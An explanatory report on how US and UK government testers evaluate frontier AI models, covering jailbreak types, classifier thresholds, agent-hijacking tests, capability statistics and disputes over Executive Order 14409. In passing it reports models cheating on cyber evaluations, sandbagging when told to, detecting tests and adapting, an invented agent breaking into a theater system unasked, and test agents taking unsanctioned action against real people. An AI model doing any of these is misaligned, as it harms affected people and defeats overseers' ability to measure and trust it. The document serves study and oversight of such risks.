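# Government evaluation of frontier AI models and political disputes over safety failures

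## What do governments test, buy and regulate when they deal with frontier AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States. A model that helps a hospital find the weak points in its network can also help a criminal find them, and advice on laboratory work with viruses can likewise be used for good or harm. Governments therefore study these models as a possible danger while buying them for their own offices and armed forces.

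Officials define the frontier in different ways. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, relies on judgment. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, staff picked language models at the edge of capability that were likely to be used in high-stakes settings. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong to the most heavily regulated tier once its training has taken more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the Act, had 5 to 15 companies in mind, and they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

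The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, defines a "covered frontier model" solely by whether its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A model that is excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking could therefore be in the EU's top tier without meeting the American definition.

### Safeguards and the ways around them

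Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers train the model to refuse such tasks, and they also filter or monitor its inputs and outputs and ban the accounts of people who misuse it. The tasks that most worry developers are cyberattacks and the development of biological or chemical weapons.

Suppose a developer has promised stage magicians that its model will never explain how a trick works. The developer trains the model to refuse when asked. Training sometimes fails, so the developer adds a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads each question and answer and blocks any it flags as giving away a secret.

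Some requests are hard for the classifier to sort. It should block "How does the woman survive the saw?" and allow "When does the show start?", but a request from a carpenter who wants to build a box with a false bottom falls somewhere in between. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post about one of its models, explains that the company sets its classifiers to block many requests it knows are probably innocent, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls this buffer a safety margin, and it means the carpenter is refused. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake, but moving the threshold reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

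A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a model is forbidden to explain magic tricks, but a user gets it to explain the sawing trick by asking for a bedtime story about a craftsman who builds a magician's cabinet. If the same approach fails for other tricks, it is a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behavior and little more. A prompt that made the model explain any trick would be a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of forbidden behavior. Anthropic also speaks of minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, meaning harmless material that the model withholds as a precaution. A carpenter would be using one if he got the model to give him plans for a box that revealed no trick.

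That last category needs some care because Anthropic introduced it while defending its own product, and placed every jailbreak then reported for that product in it. The company also conceded that the industry had no agreed scale for jailbreak severity, so two honest people can disagree about whether the same jailbreak is minor.

No developer has yet built unbreakable safeguards. By the time of its report, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had examined, but the effort required varied enormously. Getting forbidden biological answers took its testers about 10 minutes on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. Strong safeguards are therefore those that take an attacker a lot of time and skill to break. Users of open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifier,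 and the developer cannot repair the copies already in circulation.

### What a model can do, what it will refuse, and what it does unasked

When a government asks whether a model is dangerous, it may mean any of three questions, and an answer to one can be useless for the others.

A government may want to know what the model can do, such as whether the model in the invented case can watch a film of a new illusion and work out the method. A capability evaluation measures this. Refusals would spoil the measurement, so evaluators often work on a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Developers frequently supply such versions to the US government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.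 A high score on such a test means that the knowledge is in the model, but a member of the public may still be unable to get it out.

In a safeguard evaluation, testers try to make the protected model do what it should refuse, usually by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. UK AISI researchers compared models' scores on a standard capability test with their resistance to attack, and found that capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. Resistance depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into the defenses.

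A model can also misbehave when nobody has asked it to. For example, a user might ask a model to book two seats for a sold-out magic show, and the model might break into the theater's computer to free up a pair without being told to. This involves no jailbreak, and a classifier that looks for magicians' secrets would not flag it. The EU code lists such tendencies as "propensities", separately from capabilities, and puts a model's vulnerability to having its guardrails removed in another list. It also names loss of control as a risk in its own right, in which people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

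A model's behavior can also undermine the other two measurements. A model that deliberately did badly in a capability evaluation would look safer than it is. UK AISI's researchers reported in 2025 that some models could do this when told to, but that they had not yet caught one doing it spontaneously. Models can also cheat to score better, and by July 2026 UK AISI was reporting cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

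### Tester, customer, regulator

Governments test frontier AI models to learn about them. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. UK AISI works in a similar way and, as the chairs of the EU code remarked, has no regulation to enforce. Neither body can forbid a release, and both depend on companies to grant access voluntarily, often for pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model reaches the public.

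At the end of September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The American center, CAISI, became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the new term keeps the old one's legal definition, so only the wording changed.

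As a customer, a government wants a product that does the job. In the United States, the biggest questions have come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for federal agencies, and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Both have objected to restrictions imposed by suppliers. Defense One (2026) reported that a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 required "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes another line from the strategy, in which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a developer's rules on what its customers may use a model for.

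In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) drafted a contract clause under which an AI system "must not refuse" a government request because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, which compares the drafts, reports that the agency had dropped this wording by June, along with the license to use the system for any lawful purpose.

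Governments can also restrict their own use of the AI they buy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes an administration memorandum of June 6, 2026, that prohibits unlawful surveillance of US citizens with advanced AI. It also allows officials to end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly goes against administration policy. A large buyer can thus put considerable pressure on suppliers without passing any law.

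As a regulator, a government can tell a company what it must or must not do, even if it buys nothing from that company. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on August 2, 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In China, the leading body is the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, which oversees generative AI services offered to the public.

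The American arrangement is harder to classify. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, decides which models count as covered frontier models. Developers may then voluntarily give the government early access to those models, but Trump's order expressly rules out reading its provisions on frontier models as authority for a mandatory license. To restrict a model, officials must use other powers, such as an export control directive, a Commerce Department order that limits foreign access to a technology.

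These roles conflict. For example, a government safety inspector who has to approve a magician's water-tank escape needs to know exactly how the trick works, so a model that refuses to tell her is a bad purchase. Another official in the same government, whose job is to protect magicians, wants the refusals to be as firm as possible. Both are doing their jobs properly, but a developer with only one classifier setting can't satisfy both.

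Developers can ease the conflict by selling more than one version of a model. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms, one with strong safeguards for general use and one with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners in cyber defense. Someone still has to decide which partners to trust, and under Trump's order the government may help choose who gets early access. The order reflects the government's mixed motives. It provides for officials to examine models that are unusually good at hacking before other organizations get them, and it tells the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such models, where appropriate, for their own defense.

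Testing also creates conflicting incentives. A developer that expects a bad result to lead to a ban has a reason to share less, and a tester that also serves the buyer may measure usefulness more than danger. Both concerns are plausible. CAISI agreed in March 2026 to help GSA evaluate AI systems for federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The NSA, as lawyers at Wilson Sonsini pointed out, answers to the Secretary of War and is not a civilian standards body. The department that wants fewer restrictions on the models it buys therefore also includes the official who decides which models deserve special scrutiny.

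### Four kinds of accusation

Disputes over AI safety failures tend to run together four accusations that call for quite different evidence.

A safety failure can mean that a jailbreak got through the developer's safeguards. UK AISI has broken every safeguard it tried to break, so a jailbreak alone can't distinguish a careless developer from a careful one. It is more useful to know how much the jailbreak unlocked, how hard the attacker had to work, and whether a weaker model or a library book would have given the same answer.

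A developer may instead be accused of having no safeguards where it needed them. A user asks how the woman survives the saw, and the model explains. UK AISI's testers saw models answer malicious requests this way, even in categories of misuse that the developer had otherwise defended. The facts are usually easy to establish, since another user can type the same request, so people argue about what the developer should have blocked. The line between missing and bypassed safeguards is not sharp. Some of the systems that UK AISI tested gave way to basic jailbreaks that were already widely available, and safeguards that anyone can bypass offer little protection.

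A customer's complaint that safeguards are too strict can refer to two easily confused restrictions. The model may refuse a request, as it refused the safety inspector, and engineers can change this by retraining the model or adjusting a classifier. Or the contract may forbid a use that the model would carry out. For example, the developer's usage policy might bar any customer from using the model to expose a magician. The customer has to negotiate changes to that policy with the developer, and testing the model will not reveal what the policy forbids.

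Finally, a developer or an outside evaluator may have lost control of a model during testing, so that it took actions nobody authorized, such as escaping its closed test environment. Safeguards against misuse by customers offer little protection in these cases, particularly when evaluators have deliberately removed them to measure capability. Investigators have to ask what the model did, what it had been told to do, and how well the testers had contained it. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

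## How does a government test a model, and what can the result show?

To evaluate a model, government testers obtain it, choose tasks, give it tools and a budget, score its work, compare the scores with those of other models or of people, and write a report. Their choices at each step can change the result. CAISI and UK AISI have published enough about their methods for outsiders to follow most of those choices.

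### Getting access

Testers who use the public interface get the finished product with its safeguards, which suits a safeguard evaluation. For a capability evaluation, the developer may give them access to an early version or one with some safeguards switched off. Testers have the fullest access when they have the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, because they can then run the model on their own computers.

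CAISI combined several kinds of access in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its evaluation of an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. It downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers, and it reached the American comparison models through cloud services. In the capability tests, CAISI ran the strongest American models without system-level safeguards such as classifiers, but the models kept the refusals learned in training. In the safeguard tests, it used the American models in the form available to the public.

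A wrong setting can make a good downloaded model score poorly, so CAISI checked that it could reproduce two scores Z.ai had published. It did not test Z.ai's own online service, and it warned that results there might differ, especially for security and safeguards.

### Choosing tasks and drawing out ability

UK AISI tests models on cyber tasks of two sizes. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The institute grades these tasks by the expertise a person would need to do them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, eight require more than ten years in the field, and the rest fall in between.

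The larger tasks take place in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that completes all 32 steps can probably attack a small, badly defended network, but its success is poor evidence that it could attack a well-defended one.

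The answers to public tasks may be in a model's training data, so CAISI keeps some tasks private. One of these, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026, it solved 74% of a well-known public set of software problems, compared with 79% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Exposure to the public problems could explain the wider gap on PortBench, but PortBench may also be a harder test that separates strong models from weaker ones.

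The score also depends on how hard the testers try to get the model's best performance. UK AISI allowed five attempts at each narrow task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (words or fragments of words) per attempt, and 100 million tokens for each run on the range. CAISI set GLM-5.2 to reason for as long as it could and used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, without which its scores in that subject were 5 to 10% lower. UK AISI acknowledged that it had not tuned its setup to the open-weight models and had probably underestimated them slightly. Because errors of this kind always underestimate the model, a capability test shows the minimum it can do, and testers with more money or patience may get a higher score.

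### Marking and comparing

Some tests give partial credit instead of only marking answers right or wrong. In ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, a model gets a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser and has to build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. It can earn up to 16 "flags" for steps that range from crashing the software to running code of its choice.

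A scorer who looks only at the final answer can mistake cheating for skill. In tests by the security company Irregular, Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by cheating, as Pogorelec reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

CAISI combines a model's results on many tests into one number using item response theory, a method for rating students and exam questions together. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

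CAISI publishes a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times higher, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. A model that was very good at mathematics but very bad at hacking would get a middling score that didn't accurately describe its ability in either area.

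CAISI then converts the score into a lag by finding the American model with a similar score and checking when it came out. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. UK AISI put the same DeepSeek model five months behind on its narrow cyber tasks. The two figures are compatible because CAISI averaged over five fields and UK AISI tested one.

Comparisons with people rest on less evidence. According to Digital Today, UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a task that might take a human expert 12 hours. This comparison covers only one task, and the human time is an estimate.

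### Testing the safeguards

CAISI's two uses of ExploitBench on GLM-5.2 show the difference between capability and safeguard evaluations. In the capability evaluation, GLM-5.2 captured 21% of the flags, Opus 4.8 captured 38%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview captured 57%. In the safeguard evaluation, CAISI ran ten of the tasks with the safeguards on and counted how many messages passed before the model or its filters stopped the work. GLM-5.2 was the weakest of the three models at building exploits, but its safeguards never stopped it before the limit of 300 messages.

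GLM-5.2 looked safer in another test. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. It submitted them first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 publicly known jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. Its training had apparently taught it to refuse such work when the user states a malicious purpose, but not when the user leaves the purpose out. If CAISI had run only this test, it would have reported strong safeguards.

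An answer can comply with a request and still be useless. CAISI had other AI models judge whether each answer fully complied, and it also measured how much relevant detail the answer contained. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI did not check the biology answers for accuracy, so a confident but wrong answer would have counted against the safeguards as much as a correct one.

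CAISI tests for what it calls agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent does something harmful that its user never asked for. The tests take place in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For GLM-5.2, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on a practice set of scenarios, chose the most effective one for each situation, and then measured its success on a separate set. Using a separate set prevents an attack that succeeded by luck in practice from appearing more effective than it is. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

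### What a run of failures proves

Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get the magicians' model to explain how the woman survives the saw, and they fail every time. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and no attempt affects any other, the probability of 1,000 straight failures is (1 − *p*)^1000. This stays above 5% as long as *p* is below about 0.3%, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound on the success rate. Dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound.

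If the true rate is 0.03%, a tenth of the upper bound, the testers had a 74% chance of seeing no successes. But an attacker who makes 10,000 independent tries has about a 95% chance of learning the secret, because the probability that every try fails is 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%. To cut the attacker's chance to 5%, the developer would have to bring the success rate down to about 0.0005%, and testers would need about 580,000 failures in a row to establish that rate with the same confidence.

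Capability tests often involve far fewer attempts. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 failed to build a complete exploit in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of similar flaws, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%. The model completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%.

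Real attempts are rarely independent. A thousand rewordings of one idea may all fail for the same reason, in which case the testers have tried only one thing and the 0.3% bound is too low. Attackers also learn from their failures and from each other. *Security Stress Test*, by researchers at the AI safety organization FAR.AI, describes how a jailbreak published for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Once such a prompt is public, the next person's chance of success has little to do with the average success rate across the testers' prompts.

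Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. An attacker who keeps repeating a hopeless approach will fail however many times he tries. A developer that monitors its service may also ban him long before his ten-thousandth attempt, but it cannot ban someone who has downloaded the weights.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The first report came out on September 30, 2025, and covered DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard tests, to compare them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

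In December 2025 CAISI published scores for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking beside the earlier ones. The scores below, in percent, are from five of the eight capability tests in that comparison.

| Test | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
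| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek's lag varied with the subject and the comparison model. V3.1 trailed GPT-5 by more than 33 points on hacking challenges and by less than one point on general knowledge. It beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the group, on six of the eight tests and trailed it on the two that involved hacking.

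The gap was wider in the security results. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, was on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

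FAR.AI's later test of DeepSeek V4 Pro produced similar results. The model refused every direct harmful request, but low-skill attacks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time. However, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from another developer, resisted hijacking and jailbreaks much better in CAISI's tests. The weaknesses that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to Chinese models in general.

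CAISI also tested political content, which is neither a capability nor a safeguard in the usual sense. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The results also depended on the language of the question. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so testing the model only in English would miss most of this. The test covers only one party's narratives, so it cannot reveal a slant toward anyone else's.

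CAISI's findings on cost changed within a year. In 2025 it found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025). By spring 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run on its cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. AP (2026) reported in July that lower prices were helping Chinese models win American users.

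Findings about capability became outdated even faster. On July 23, 2026, the British and American institutes reported that Kimi K3 was well below the best American models. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, which also built complete exploits in about 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

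In September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Anthropic's researchers agreed that it was strong, and they got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer et al., *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The same attacks all failed against Anthropic's own protected models. That comparison needs independent confirmation, because Anthropic was testing its own models and competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3.

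### How officials used the findings

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the 2025 report as a national victory. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results support a warning to companies that want to build agents on those DeepSeek models, but not a general verdict on foreign AI, because CAISI compared the models of one Chinese company with those of two American ones.

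In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited NIST's finding on Z.ai's newest model to argue that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The committees treated the models' strength as a reason for alarm, whereas an official in 2025 had cited their weakness as a reason to avoid them. Both arguments can be right, since a model can be easy to hijack and also useful to a hacker, but this means that either a good or a bad score can be used to argue against Chinese models. The committees added that these models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations would miss, and no test result could fully settle that concern.

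The most direct objection to the DeepSeek comparison came from Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency, which pointed out that CAISI had chosen the benchmarks, their weights and the American models used for comparison, and that such choices shape the conclusion. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro partly answers this objection. CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks before it saw the results, gave each of the five fields equal weight, and published its rule for choosing the American model in the cost comparison.

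This rules out picking tests after the fact, but people can still disagree about which tests belong in the set. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's set, it looked eight months behind. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because DeepSeek had an interest in choosing tests that suited its model, and CAISI's set included private tasks that DeepSeek could not have prepared for.

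The safeguard comparisons raise a separate problem of fairness. In the GLM-5.2 study, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' classifiers and the Chinese models without any added filters. It explained that a company running the Chinese models on its own servers would get them without filters. Such a company can therefore use the comparison to judge what to expect, but the comparison cannot show whose training produced the more reliable refusals.

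Some Chinese commentary questions the motive behind American assessments in general. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2026 that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The editors who introduced a Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) replied that such lists of threats ultimately serve to lobby for suppressing China. They were criticizing the think tank, not CAISI, but CAISI's own mandate refers to "adversary" systems, and Lutnick's remarks make it harder for CAISI to present itself as a neutral examiner.

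### Limits on what testers can learn

A 72-hour deadline would add to the time pressure that testers already face. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 one week after the model appeared and a few days before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights. Because of how the company hosted the model, they could run only a selection of tests, and the model's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error. Readers could also draw different lessons from the short report. The agencies led with the gap between Kimi K3 and the frontier, while TechInformed put the completed network attack in its headline.

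CAISI had more time with GLM-5.2 and dated its report July 8, 2026, about three weeks after the model's release. Anyone could have downloaded the weights by then, so even an alarming result would have come too late to stop people from getting the model.

With closed models, timing is less of a problem because a developer can provide access before release. But only the developer can switch off the filters, and if it refuses, testers can use only the public interface. Testers may also have to stop because of problems with their own tests. UK AISI explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of its tests acted against real people, and that it could resume most of its testing only around October 1.

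Much of the work is also not public, since CAISI tests some models before release and its agreements allow testing in classified settings, according to NIST. Secrecy keeps dangerous details from attackers and private tasks out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test or learning whether a developer fixed the problems testers found.

OpenAI has reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may behave better in tests than in everyday use.

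## Who tests frontier models for the United States, and under what rules?

Two federal bodies have a claim to the job of testing frontier models. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, has agreements with the developers and several years of testing experience. The NSA, in the Department of War, has had the authority since June 2026 to decide which models are so good at hacking that they need special handling. No act of Congress requires developers to submit their models to either body.

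### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and red-teaming results to the government. The Commerce Department then set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on pre-deployment tests of one model from each company.

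President Trump ended the reporting requirement when he revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The AI Safety Institute remained, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce, a national security group that CAISI convenes. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The government now wanted to know more about the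 models, but NIST still described any improvements that developers make after a test as voluntary.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Four weeks later, on June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the most sensitive part of the work to other agencies. Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to set up a new system: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). They had to consult several others, including the Commerce Secretary (acting through the director of NIST), but the order does not mention CAISI.

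The officials' first task was to create a classified benchmarking process that measures how well models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The wording is slightly ambiguous because the three officials "determine the threshold" and the NSA director then makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold or finding that a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets this as giving the director both powers. The NSA director must consult the president's science adviser, the head of CISA, and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, but none of them has a veto.

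The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer that joins can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. The order also calls for confidentiality and security rules to protect the developer's secrets while officials have the model.

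Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1, the government could get access on August 2, 60 days before the public. The order does not make clear when the period should start if a developer has no early partners. Because the order says "up to" 30 days, a developer that offered two days would be within its terms.

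The order gives officials no new power to delay a release if they dislike what they find. Its clause against "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" limits only what they can do under Section 3, so they can still use powers they have under other laws. Within weeks, the Commerce Department had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

The order doesn't give developers much protection either because, like most executive orders, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model would have to sue under some other law.

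An earlier draft, from May, allowed the government 90 days instead of 30, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. Thirty days should be enough for a fairly thorough evaluation, since CAISI finished its report on GLM-5.2 in about three weeks. Ninety days would also have given a developer time to repair its safeguards and the testers time to attack them again.

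However, a developer that held back a finished model for the longer period of 90 days would have lost more than a third of the eight-month lead that CAISI had measured over DeepSeek, whereas a 30-day delay would use up about an eighth. Either loss would be smaller if government testers worked while the developer was still running its own tests.

### CAISI goes quiet

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. The Journal's sources described a dispute inside the administration, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that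 CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

Objections came from Trump's own party as well as from industry. OpenAI had asked for a stronger CAISI the week before. On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, released a letter asking Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His *CAISI Letter* (2026) pointed out that the center had taken a leading role in showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and where their security was weak.

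Between July and September, CAISI still reported its findings on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but all three models are Chinese, and American models appeared only for comparison. Most of the evaluations CAISI published before June were also of Chinese models, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the instruction suppressed. The clearest loss is the kind of report the institute published in 2024 on what testers found in a new American model before its release.

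### The unpublished framework

The three officials had until August 1 to finish the framework. On August 3, a White House official said it "was complete by the deadline", but the White House would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff went through it in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

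Only companies in the process would see the framework's details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the order does not require the government to publish the framework, and that outsiders did not know whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner. That question matters to Britain, which has its own testers and already works with CAISI. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

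Outsiders have therefore had to judge the framework from the order and from leaks. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* concluded from the leaks that the framework seemed to leave out many of the main concerns about AI safety. The order gives this view some support, because its benchmark covers only hacking. Under its own agreements, CAISI can still test for biological dangers or a tendency to act without permission, but the results would not trigger anything in the order.

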